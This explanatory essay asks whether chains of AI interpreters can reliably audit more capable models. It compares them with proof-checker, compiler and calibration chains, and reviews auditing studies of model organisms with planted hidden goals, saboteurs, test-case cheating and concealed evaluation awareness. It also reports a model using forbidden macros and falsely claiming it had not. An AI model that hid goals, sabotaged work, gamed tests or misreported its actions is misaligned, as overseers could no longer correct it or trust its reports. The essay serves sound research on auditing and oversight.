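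*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares this decline to rare surnames dying out in small villages. Each generation is a limited sample of the last, so rare things can disappear by chance. In a chain of interpreters, descriptions of hidden goals would be among the rarest explanations, and a successor trained on its predecessor's summaries might never see one. The paper lists real data and selection by a verifier among the possible remedies. Real data here would mean activations from models with known secrets, paired with correct descriptions.

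Selection works only as well as the verifier's tests. *SAHOO* (2026) offers some evidence on this from a system that repeatedly improved its own answers under a set of constraints. It reports no constraint violations on 126 programming and mathematics tasks, but 170 on 63 truthfulness tasks. A computer can check answers to programming and mathematics tasks, whereas an interpreter's claims are usually more like the truthfulness questions.

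Tests can even favour the wrong successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates beliefs that survive from one generation to the next if they look good to an evaluator. Small random changes between generations were enough for deceptive beliefs to become established, and stronger selection slightly lowered the models' true value. Changing the tests over time did not help by itself. Only a combination of measures reduced deception and raised true value without making the models less competitive.

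The simulation models abstract beliefs, but the mechanism could apply to interpreters. Engineers who keep the candidate that Interpreter 1 rates highest tend to favour one that shares Interpreter 1's mistakes. Repeating this selection at every link could push *a* above 1 for exactly the errors that the verifiers can't detect.

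## When do chains of checkers hold in mathematics, software and measurement?

Long chains of checkers already work in a few fields. A small proof checker has verified a stronger one, which verified the next, and so on for ten steps. Programmers build each new compiler with an older one, and laboratories calibrate each instrument against a more accurate one. Fairly specific features keep errors from multiplying along these chains, and AI interpreters have only some of those features.

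### A proof checker that verifies its successors

A theorem prover is a program that helps people find and check formal proofs, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Engineers use provers to verify chips and software because the proofs are too long and tedious for people to check. But a prover that can handle such proofs is complicated, and a bug could make it accept a false statement. The developers of ACL2, a widely used prover, fixed reasoning errors in one release after another between 1998 and 2009. As with interpreters, a checker simple enough for people to trust seems too weak to be useful.

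Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, avoids this problem with a prover called Milawa. Its first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive steps of reasoning. People can read this program and compare it with the rules of the logic. Level 2 also accepts some shortcuts. One goes from "(A or B) or C" to "A or (B or C)" in a single step, where Level 1 needs eight, and another replaces 126 steps.

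Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one has to accept a proof of this statement, called the fidelity claim:

for every *x* that the new checker accepts, there is a proof *p* that Level 1 accepts and that has the same conclusion as *x*.

Level 1 checks the proof that Level 2 is faithful, Level 2 checks the proof that Level 3 is faithful, and so on up to Level 11, which can apply a whole sequence of proof techniques in one step. Myreen and Davis (2011) report in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* that the original checker has 100 functions and 800 lines of code, and the finished prover has 2,000 functions.

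Davis chose Milawa's levels for practical reasons. Each level had to make later proofs much shorter, and the level below had to be able to check the proof of the new level's fidelity. A single jump from Level 1 to Level 11 would have been just as sound, but the proof was far too large for his computers. In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, every extra step was another chance to fail. Extra levels in Milawa don't add risk in that way, because a correct checker never accepts an invalid proof.

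Davis also used the finished prover to find the fidelity proofs, before he had any reason to trust it. He then translated each proof into a form that the level below could check. A bug in the prover might have produced a bad proof, but the lower level would have rejected it. He didn't want to trust the prover just because it had verified itself, which he compares to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

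In an interpreter chain, Interpreter 2 could similarly do most of the work of justifying its explanations, if Interpreter 1 could check the justification line by line. The debate protocols have a similar aim, but their judges have to weigh arguments, and a persuasive argument can be wrong.

### Shorter proofs, no new theorems

Davis built the same two proofs at different levels to see how much the shortcuts helped. Sizes are in millions of conses, the pairs that the Lisp programming language uses to build its data.

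| Checker | Proof about a rule of logic: size | Time to check | Proof about Milawa's evaluator: size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,681 | 191 minutes | Computer ran out of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 441 | 49 minutes | 8,289 | 524 minutes |
| Level 4 | 62 | 7 minutes | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 36 | 6 minutes | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 11 | 0.8 | 13 seconds | 27 | 3 minutes |

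Level 11 is far more useful than Level 1, but Level 1 could in principle establish every theorem that Level 11 can. Moore, in *Milawa*, adds the condition "resource constraints aside", because nobody has to write out the Level 1 proof. Davis proves only that it exists. An attempt to write out the proof about the evaluator failed after his computer had used more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

Trust carries over from one level to the next because later levels save time and memory without adding new conclusions. In a chain of interpreters, the equivalent would be a successor that gives only explanations its predecessor could also have reached with much more time. Such a chain could still help with a very large target model, but not with one that used concepts the first interpreter lacked.

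The fidelity claim also covers only one kind of error. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) points out that it would be safe to install a checker that accepts no proofs. Such a checker does no harm in mathematics, because a missing proof doesn't make anyone believe a false theorem. An interpreter chain would also need a guarantee against omissions, such as failing to report a model's hidden goal.

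### From the logic to the machine

Reading Level 1 doesn't show that a computer will run it correctly. Davis and Myreen therefore ask whether the logic is sound, whether Milawa's code follows the logic, and whether the software that runs the code does so correctly. They consider the last question the hardest, because that software is often much more complicated than the critical part of a prover. They wrote a simpler replacement, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of machine code.

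They then used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to verify everything from the logic to the machine code. Their main theorem is that Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports only formulas that are true in Milawa's logic. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran all of Milawa's levels to show that it does useful work. Developing and verifying the two programs took about four person-years.

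The verification uncovered two small bugs in Milawa's kernel, the 1,700 lines that contain Level 1 and the commands around it. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other let through definitions with badly formed lists of inputs. Davis and Myreen don't see how either could lead to a false theorem. But Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people had read it without noticing either bug. An interpreter is harder to check because it has billions of weights that nobody can read.

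Even this chain rests on unproved assumptions. HOL4 or the computer it ran on might have a fault, or the mathematical model of the processor might be wrong. Milawa also depends on an operating system, which almost certainly has bugs. And the proof could be correct but establish the wrong statement, if the formal definitions don't express what Davis and Myreen meant.

Computers can also make mistakes, so Davis had earlier checked all 13,563 of Milawa's theorems on four computers with several versions of Lisp. Eleven of the 18 combinations finished, taking between 19 hours and 13 days. The other seven crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. Unlike a panel of language models, Davis's computers all applied the same written rules, so the repetition only had to catch faults in the machines and their software.

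### The limit from Gödel's theorem

Milawa's later levels use the same logic as Level 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, is an obstacle to any chain in which each system certifies a logically stronger one. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with explicit rules can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic.

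If Gödel's theorem prevents a system *T* from proving its own consistency, *T* also can't prove the consistency of a stronger system *S*, which can prove everything *T* can and more. Any contradiction in *T* would also be a contradiction in *S*. So if *T* could prove that *S* is consistent, it could prove its own consistency too, which the theorem rules out.

Milawa avoids the problem because its fidelity claim is only that the new checker accepts nothing Level 1 couldn't prove, not that Level 1's theorems are true. Davis gives an ordinary mathematical argument, for people to read, that those theorems are true. Davis and Myreen later proved it in the logic of HOL4, which is stronger and more expressive than Milawa's. John Harrison had to work around the same limit when he verified the logic of another prover, HOL Light. In one proof he added an axiom to show that the ordinary logic was consistent,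 and in another he used the ordinary logic to verify a version with one axiom removed.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers on the theory of AI agents, discussed what this means for an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. The agent can't predict everything its successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. In the formal version, an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe.

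Suppose the successor uses the same formal system as the agent. The agent wants to prove, for every action, "if this system proves that the action is safe, then it is safe." According to Löb's theorem, the system can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to check every action itself, which defeats the purpose of a successor. One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker system, which can prove less than its predecessor's, but a simple version of this scheme works for only a fixed number of generations.

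Fallenstein and Soares use formal proofs as a manageable model of how an agent could reason about a successor it can't predict. They don't expect real agents to act only on proofs. The limit still allows a weaker interpreter to check a more capable one. Level 11 is much more capable than Level 1 without being logically stronger, and people can measure that an interpreter is right 95 percent of the time without proving anything about its logic. The theorems only rule out a series of ever logically stronger systems in which each can guarantee the next.

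### What a compiler can pass on

A compiler translates human-readable source code into machine code that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the existing version to build the next one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains how this lets a fault pass from one version to the next with no trace in the source.

He begins with a harmless example. To add a new symbol to the language, a programmer writes the number it stands for into the compiler's source and builds a new version. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol itself, because the new version already translates it correctly. From then on, the source no longer contains the number, but each compiler builds it into the next.

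A malicious change can spread in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled a system's login program, the result would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second change that made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both changes into the new version. After building the altered compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who later used the altered compiler to build a new one from the clean source would get another altered compiler.

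Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from an untrusted compiler. Somewhat similarly, language models have passed on a liking for owls through lists of numbers, although nobody designed the numbers to carry it.

### Two remedies

David A. Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling and described it in full in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose programmers suspect compiler A. They first translate A's source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result has different machine code from A because B translates differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies. They then use this result to translate A's source again. The output should now depend only on what A's source specifies, so it should match the original A byte for byte.

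If the results match, A's machine code corresponds to its source, unless B has the same hidden fault. B can be slow and limited, as long as it translates A's source correctly. If the results differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a date that the compiler inserts, so the programmers have to investigate. The test doesn't check whether the source is any good.

Wheeler's test depends on independence, as a panel of verifiers does, but independence helps it more because the test compares outputs exactly. Two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to lead to the same altered machine code by accident, whereas two unrelated interpreters could quite easily both say, wrongly, that a model adds by carrying the 1. Developers also can't apply the test directly to a neural network, because no readable source specifies what its weights should be.

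The other remedy is to avoid inheriting machine code wherever possible. In projects such as stage0 and GNU Mes, programmers start with a seed program so small that a person can check every byte. They use it to build a slightly more convenient tool, then a simple compiler, and after many more steps a modern compiler and the rest of the system. They build each later tool from source code that people can read, so the system doesn't depend on an old compiler that might contain a hidden fault.

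People still have to read a great deal of source code and trust the hardware. Thompson notes that he could have hidden his fault in the processor's microcode, the instructions built into the chip, where it would have been almost impossible to detect.

Training an interpreter on its predecessor's output loses the main advantage of these projects, because reading the training data doesn't reveal everything the successor will learn from it. Training each interpreter from new starting weights, on data that doesn't come from its predecessor, would be closer to rebuilding from source, but might make the new interpreter harder for its predecessor to read.

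### Calibration and uncertainty

Measurement uses chains that tolerate errors. A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken series of calibrations connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step. For example, a technician may calibrate a shop's scale with weights that a laboratory has compared with more accurate weights, and so on up to a national standard.

If the errors at different steps are independent, the uncertainties combine as

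total uncertainty = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + … + *u*ₙ²)

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the uncertainties of the individual steps. Five steps of 1 percent each therefore give √5, or about 2.2 percent. The total is less than 5 percent because some errors make the result too high and others make it too low, so they partly cancel. If all five errors always went in the same direction and had the same size, nothing would cancel and the total would be 5 percent.

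Real chains usually have a total uncertainty below 2.2 percent because the uncertainties of their steps are not equal. Laboratories try to calibrate each instrument against a considerably more accurate one. If the uncertainties are 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent from the national standard down to the shop, the total is about 1.05 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the last step.

A calibration chain starts from its most accurate link, the national standard, whereas an interpreter chain starts from its least capable links, people and Interpreter 1. A calibration chain can accept small errors at every step because its references are better than the instruments that depend on them. In an interpreter chain, the verifier's uncertainty about a stronger successor may well be larger than the successor's own uncertainty.

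False explanations don't cancel, either. If one interpreter invents a goal and the next overlooks one, the two mistakes don't add up to a correct account. The square-root formula applies only when the errors are independent numbers spread around a true value. Developers who used it for a chain of interpreters would probably get a much too optimistic result.

Calibration also applies only over a stated range. A technician who has tested a scale up to 30 kilograms can't promise that it will be accurate at 300. Every successor in an interpreter chain works outside the tested range, because it has to explain models more capable than the ones people used to test the first interpreter.

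### Can interpreters meet the same conditions?

Each of these chains has a written specification, a base that people can inspect, and a check that is exact or has a known uncertainty.

| Chain | Specification | Base | Check at each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | The axioms and rules of the logic | An 800-line checker | Proof of the fidelity claim |
| Compiler | Readable source code | A tiny seed program or an unrelated compiler | Rebuild from source or byte-for-byte comparison |
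| Measurement | The definition of the unit | A national standard | Comparison with a stated uncertainty |
| Interpreter | None that researchers agree on | A model that people can test but not read | Scores and samples of test cases |

The most serious gap is the missing specification. Davis could state the fidelity claim because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Researchers have no comparable definition of a correct explanation, or of one faithful enough for a given use. Developers could write their own standard, but they would then face the last of Davis and Myreen's doubts, that the formal statement might not match what people meant.

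For some claims, developers could use a narrower standard and require each explanation to predict the result of an experiment, such as how much a model's accuracy on addition will fall if they disable a certain component. Ordinary software can run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction. The chain would then rest on this software, whose code people can read, instead of on Interpreter 1. The same code could test explanations from an interpreter of any strength, and the results would have a measurable uncertainty.

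This would make part of an interpreter's work checkable the way Milawa's proofs are. But different explanations can still predict the same result, so somebody has to choose experiments to distinguish them.

The claim that a model has no hidden goal is the hardest to fit into this scheme, because it covers every situation the model might encounter, while experiments cover only the cases that somebody runs. The fidelity claim can begin with "for every *x*" because a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once.

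## What ground truth could anchor a link?

People sometimes know the right answer in a particular case, even without a general definition of a correct explanation. They may have written the program a network runs or trained a secret into it. They may also be able to look the answer up in a record or predict what an experiment should show. Any of these can anchor a link, but they differ in how an interpreter could pass the test for the wrong reason, and in whether people could still build the test for a target more capable than themselves.

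### Networks built from programs

People know most about a network when they have written its program, as with the circuits in the benchmark of Khan and colleagues. Engineers can compile such networks with Tracr or take them from the InterpBench collection. Knowing the program lets them count what an interpreter leaves out as well as what it gets wrong, which other anchors rarely allow.

An interpreter that passes has either recovered the mechanism or, like the coding agent in a few of those experiments, worked from example inputs and outputs alone. Engineers could prevent the second case by testing interpreters on pairs of networks that give the same answers in different ways. One network might add by carrying the 1, while the other estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately, as Claude does. An interpreter that gave the textbook explanation of carrying the 1 for both networks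 would be wrong about one of them.

Software can also combine small programs into networks too large for anyone to follow, and the answer key stays exact because ordinary code keeps track of the parts. But the mechanisms are still ones that somebody could write down, and nobody can write a program that converses like a language model. Success on such networks may also not carry over to language models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro described the networks best and then did worst on a circuit in Llama.

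### Secrets that engineers plant

For questions about goals, engineers can train a hidden trait into an ordinary language model. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The engineers don't know how the model implements the trait, but they know what they trained it to do.

The best-known example comes from an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.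 To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the target is exploiting known errors in reward models. Listing its odd habits isn't enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the task to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Anthropic reports that with a natural language autoencoder, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, even though it could not search the target's training data. Without one, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's explanations described this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder's training text had not mentioned the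 Oxford study, although its weights started as a copy of the target's.

This is good evidence that the interpreter can read something the target was hiding. But the researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors. When interpreters were trained on a later layer, their outputs included particular habits but not the idea behind them. Auditors who didn't already know the secret wouldn't have that earlier work to guide their choice of layer. The researchers also had to extend an earlier study's grading rules, which gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. That seems reasonable, but the success rate now depends partly on what graders count as finding the goal.

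With a detection rate of 15 percent, a negative result is also very weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If a company initially put the probability of a hidden goal at 50 percent, a single audit that found nothing would lower it only to 46 percent, even if the auditor never raised a false alarm.

More training doesn't necessarily improve these interpreters. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether they reveal the target's hidden knowledge, detect when a hint has misled it, and detect when it makes something up without saying so. Performance on all the tests rose early in training, but on some of the auditing tests it could fall with further training. Developers would need cases with known answers to tell when to stop.

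### How much depends on the planting

*AuditBench* shows how much the results depend on the way engineers plant a trait. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from invented documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then trained each one not to confess, using one of two methods. The tougher method also included examples of confessions marked as bad answers.

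An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses in each attempt, and succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the overall results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
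| Helper model starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model, though tools that did were sometimes very useful. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But none of the tools that look inside the model helped identify a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

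The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but 22.2 percent for models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training. On the second group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than about 2 percentage points. Developers who tested an interpreter only on the first group would greatly overestimate it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future model with a goal of its own, so they recommend testing on many kinds of model.

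They also found that an investigator could miss the right conclusion even when a tool supplied the right evidence. One model organism cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. A tool that lists the model's active features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An anchor for a link therefore has to test the verifier's conclusion as well as the interpreter's output.

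### Audits with harmless models mixed in

A fair test of an auditor needs harmless models too, because an auditor that accused every model of having a secret would find all the planted ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models and three saboteurs, which they trained to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for the harmless models.

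The agent's own reports identified only one of the three. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost the evidence when it combined thousands of these summaries into one report. In a chain, Interpreter 1 could similarly detect a suspicious explanation but leave it out of its verdict.

This is an easy test because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Treutlein and colleagues name concealment, subtler sabotage and awareness of being tested as the next things to try. Earlier automated agents missed some planted behaviours, and the one described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uncovered seven out of ten.

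### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

Planting a trait can leave traces that a natural trait would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 organisms with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the planted trait and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five words or word fragments. The average difference still reflected the trait. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write recipes in response to unrelated requests.

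An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. An interpreter could therefore pass by recognising what the recent training was about, even if it couldn't read a goal.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace, but it can also stop the model from fully learning the trait. Karvonen and colleagues found this when they made ordinary chat half of the training data for their models that gave dangerous advice. Nearly all of the models behaved well on everything outside their one subject, which left little broader misbehaviour for an interpreter to detect. The researchers describe their tests as simplified and narrow.

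Engineers should also check what a much simpler tool can find. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how strongly a model favours each possible next word before and after training. On the organism with the invented Oxford study, the words that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". The first two relate to particular preferences (Kotlin is a programming language), and the third relates to the theme that all the preferences share. If counting words is enough to find a secret, finding the same secret with an interpreter is very weak evidence that the interpreter works.

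The main worry is that goals that develop by themselves may be more spread out than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, since they planted each behaviour explicitly with narrow training. But some planted traits are harder to find than a natural one might be, because engineers have trained the model to conceal them. Failure to find planted traits is therefore stronger evidence about an interpreter than success, because an interpreter that misses a secret loyalty planted by engineers probably can't be trusted to find one that nobody intended.

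Planting a trait doesn't require understanding the target model, so engineers could plant one in a model more capable than themselves. They would still have to check that the trait took hold. *AuditBench* did this by putting each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its planted trait. A very capable model might recognise such situations as tests, and might conceal things much better than people know how to train it to.

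### A label for every prompt

A model's suspicion that it is being tested comes and goes, unlike a hidden motivation, which is always present. To check whether an interpreter detects the suspicion, researchers need to know on which prompts the model had it. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle this, because the question may prompt the suspicion. What the model says unprompted is no more reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5 percent against 12.5), but mentioned being tested less often unprompted (2.3 percent against 11.0).

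*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which reports these figures, describes a way to get labels. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add § to their answers whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning but keep adding the sign. When told in the prompt that it belonged to this family, the model added § to 99.7 percent of its answers to exam questions and 14.8 percent of its answers in ordinary conversations. When the prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared.

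The researchers then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from the activations before it. On a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1, the best simple classifier had a median score of 0.66 and the best activation oracle 0.63. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72. These scores come from the best of many variants, so they somewhat overstate the tools' performance. The researchers conclude that none of the tools is reliable, even though the model was responding to obvious cues.

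A tool can easily pass such a test by accident. In one set of reasoning puzzles, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. Any tool that could read the first word would have seemed to detect suspicion.

The labels contain errors. On tasks where the model had to use software tools, it rarely added the sign, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. An interpreter that correctly reported suspicion on those tasks might be marked wrong.

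### Predictions written down before an experiment

Experiments that test an explanation's predictions can anchor a link if engineers write the predictions down first. The engineers don't need to know how the target works, because they can check the predictions against its response.

The rabbit-to-mouse edit, which changed the rhyme about half the time, is an example. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so Claude would hardly have chosen either word without the edit, and a success rate of one half is much better than chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation, rather than just nudging it. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", provided they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. So a failed prediction can mean that the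 explanation is false or that the engineers intervened in the wrong place.

In the rabbit experiment, the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward for even numbers appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered Claude at the end of that line of code. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was stronger than that of steering in a random direction.

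Here the edit altered a supposed belief, and the behaviour changed to match. But the effect is fragile. How often Claude chose even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour on the public version of the model.

A false explanation can also lead to a correct prediction. Suppose an interpreter and its reconstructor both use "carrying the 1" as a label for addition. Engineers change the phrase to "borrowing a 1", the textbook method for subtraction. The reconstructor produces an activation typical of subtraction, and the target subtracts as predicted. The explanation identified the right operation, but the steps it described were wrong because the target never carried or borrowed anything.

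A better prediction would depend on the steps the target uses to add. If the component that supposedly carries the 1 does so, disabling it should cause errors on 36 + 59, which needs a carry, but not on 32 + 45, which doesn't. If the component actually works out the last digit, disabling it should cause errors on both.

Engineers can run such experiments on a target of any strength if they have its weights and can measure the result. But for a very capable target, they may need to rule out a rival explanation that no person would think of.

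### Records outside the model

The ground truth for a link is sometimes in a file. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The explanations suggested that Claude had become convinced that the user's first language was Russian, and they mentioned Russian well before the reply began. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared even before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. Across five conversations in five languages, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language Claude was about to use and rarely any other foreign language.

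Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They searched the data and found such examples. Neither the interpreter nor its verifier could have influenced those files, and the guess was specific enough that it could easily have been wrong.

The files confirm that a plausible cause existed. To show that it was the actual cause, the researchers would have to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and see whether the Russian replies stopped. A vague explanation could also pass this kind of check by luck, since a large training corpus contains something to support almost any explanation. Engineers should therefore write down what they expect to find before they search.

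Records are also better at confirming events than motives. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, one task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had used none. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program. The explanations also described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, which may well be true but isn't shown by the program.

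If the right record exists, an interpreter may add little. In the auditing game, some auditors could search the early training data, which contained the documents about the Oxford study. These auditors often found the documents almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, because they mostly looked in the later stages.

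Developers can search a very capable model's training data as easily as a weak model's. But Anthropic points out that the data behind a misaligned goal might be extremely rare, or that no particular data might be responsible. If the goal emerged through trial and reward, for example, there might be no document that explains it.

### When only the direction is known

Nobody can observe how strongly Claude suspects it is being tested, but people can change a situation in ways that should raise or lower that suspicion. An interpreter that measures suspicion should report a change in the same direction.

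Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this in three ways. They took explanations at 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as suspicious if any of them referred to a test. First they compared tests with real use. Claude's responses counted as suspicious on 26 percent of the problems in a popular programming benchmark and 16 percent of the time in a test of destructive behaviour, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. In the test of destructive behaviour, the responses themselves never mentioned the suspicion. Next they steered Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and the share of suspicious responses rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they sampled.

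Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough that they could be noise.

An interpreter could pass the first and third tests without detecting whether Claude suspects it is being tested. Exam questions have a recognizable style, and rewriting them removes it. If the interpreter recovers that style from the activation and reports "this resembles a test", it will do so less often after the rewriting, whatever Claude suspects. The steering experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added the idea of a test to every layer, including the one the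 interpreter reads, so the interpreter may partly have been reporting what they added.

A result in the right direction also doesn't show that the measured amount is accurate. In a test where Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed suspicion of a test less often than Claude's own words did. The researchers therefore use the measure only to compare situations. A reading of 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude suspects a test 26 percent of the time.

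This kind of test needs no answer key, so people could use it on a target they don't understand. But they need to know which changes should raise or lower what they are measuring. A stronger model might see through a realistic rewrite and become more suspicious. If the reading then rose, people might blame the interpreter even though it was right.

### One link with a hidden test

Suppose the company wants to anchor its second link, in which Interpreter 2 explains mid-sized models and Interpreter 1 judges the explanations. A separate team takes 100 copies of a mid-sized model and plants a different hidden goal in each. It gives another 100 copies harmless extra training. Nobody working on the interpreters knows which copies are which. For every copy, Interpreter 2 writes a report and Interpreter 1 decides whether to accept it. If Interpreter 1 accepts a report that doesn't name the copy's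 planted goal, the link has missed that goal.

Suppose the link misses none of the 100 goals and raises no false alarms. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that fits this result at 95 percent confidence, the team sets the chance equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A link that missed more than about 3 percent of such goals would have had less than a 5 percent chance of doing so well. The table gives the corresponding limit for other results.

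| Planted cases | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation treats the cases as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If the team planted the goals in ten ways, and the link always caught either all or none of the goals planted in the same way, there would be only ten separate pieces of evidence, and the limit would be 26 percent. The team should therefore vary the planting methods as well as the goals.

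The cases also have to stay hidden. Suppose the company tests 20 candidate links on the 100 cases, and keeps any with a perfect score. If each link misses 3 percent of planted goals, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. If the company retrains an interpreter on the cases it missed, it needs new cases for the next test.

The team can test Interpreter 1 separately by giving it explanations that contain planted errors. The errors should be small, because Interpreter 1 could get a perfect score at rejecting explanations of unrelated activations and still miss a single false sentence about a goal. In an experiment from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a monitoring model used an interpreter's explanation to pick out the true account of an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56 to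 64 percent of the time when the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The limit of 3 percent applies only to goals like the planted ones. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its mid-sized model has developed a hidden goal by itself, and that the link never raises false alarms. If the link misses 3 percent of natural goals too, a clean report lowers that chance to about 0.3 percent. If it misses half of them, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. The company can't learn from the 100 planted cases which miss rate is closer to the truth.
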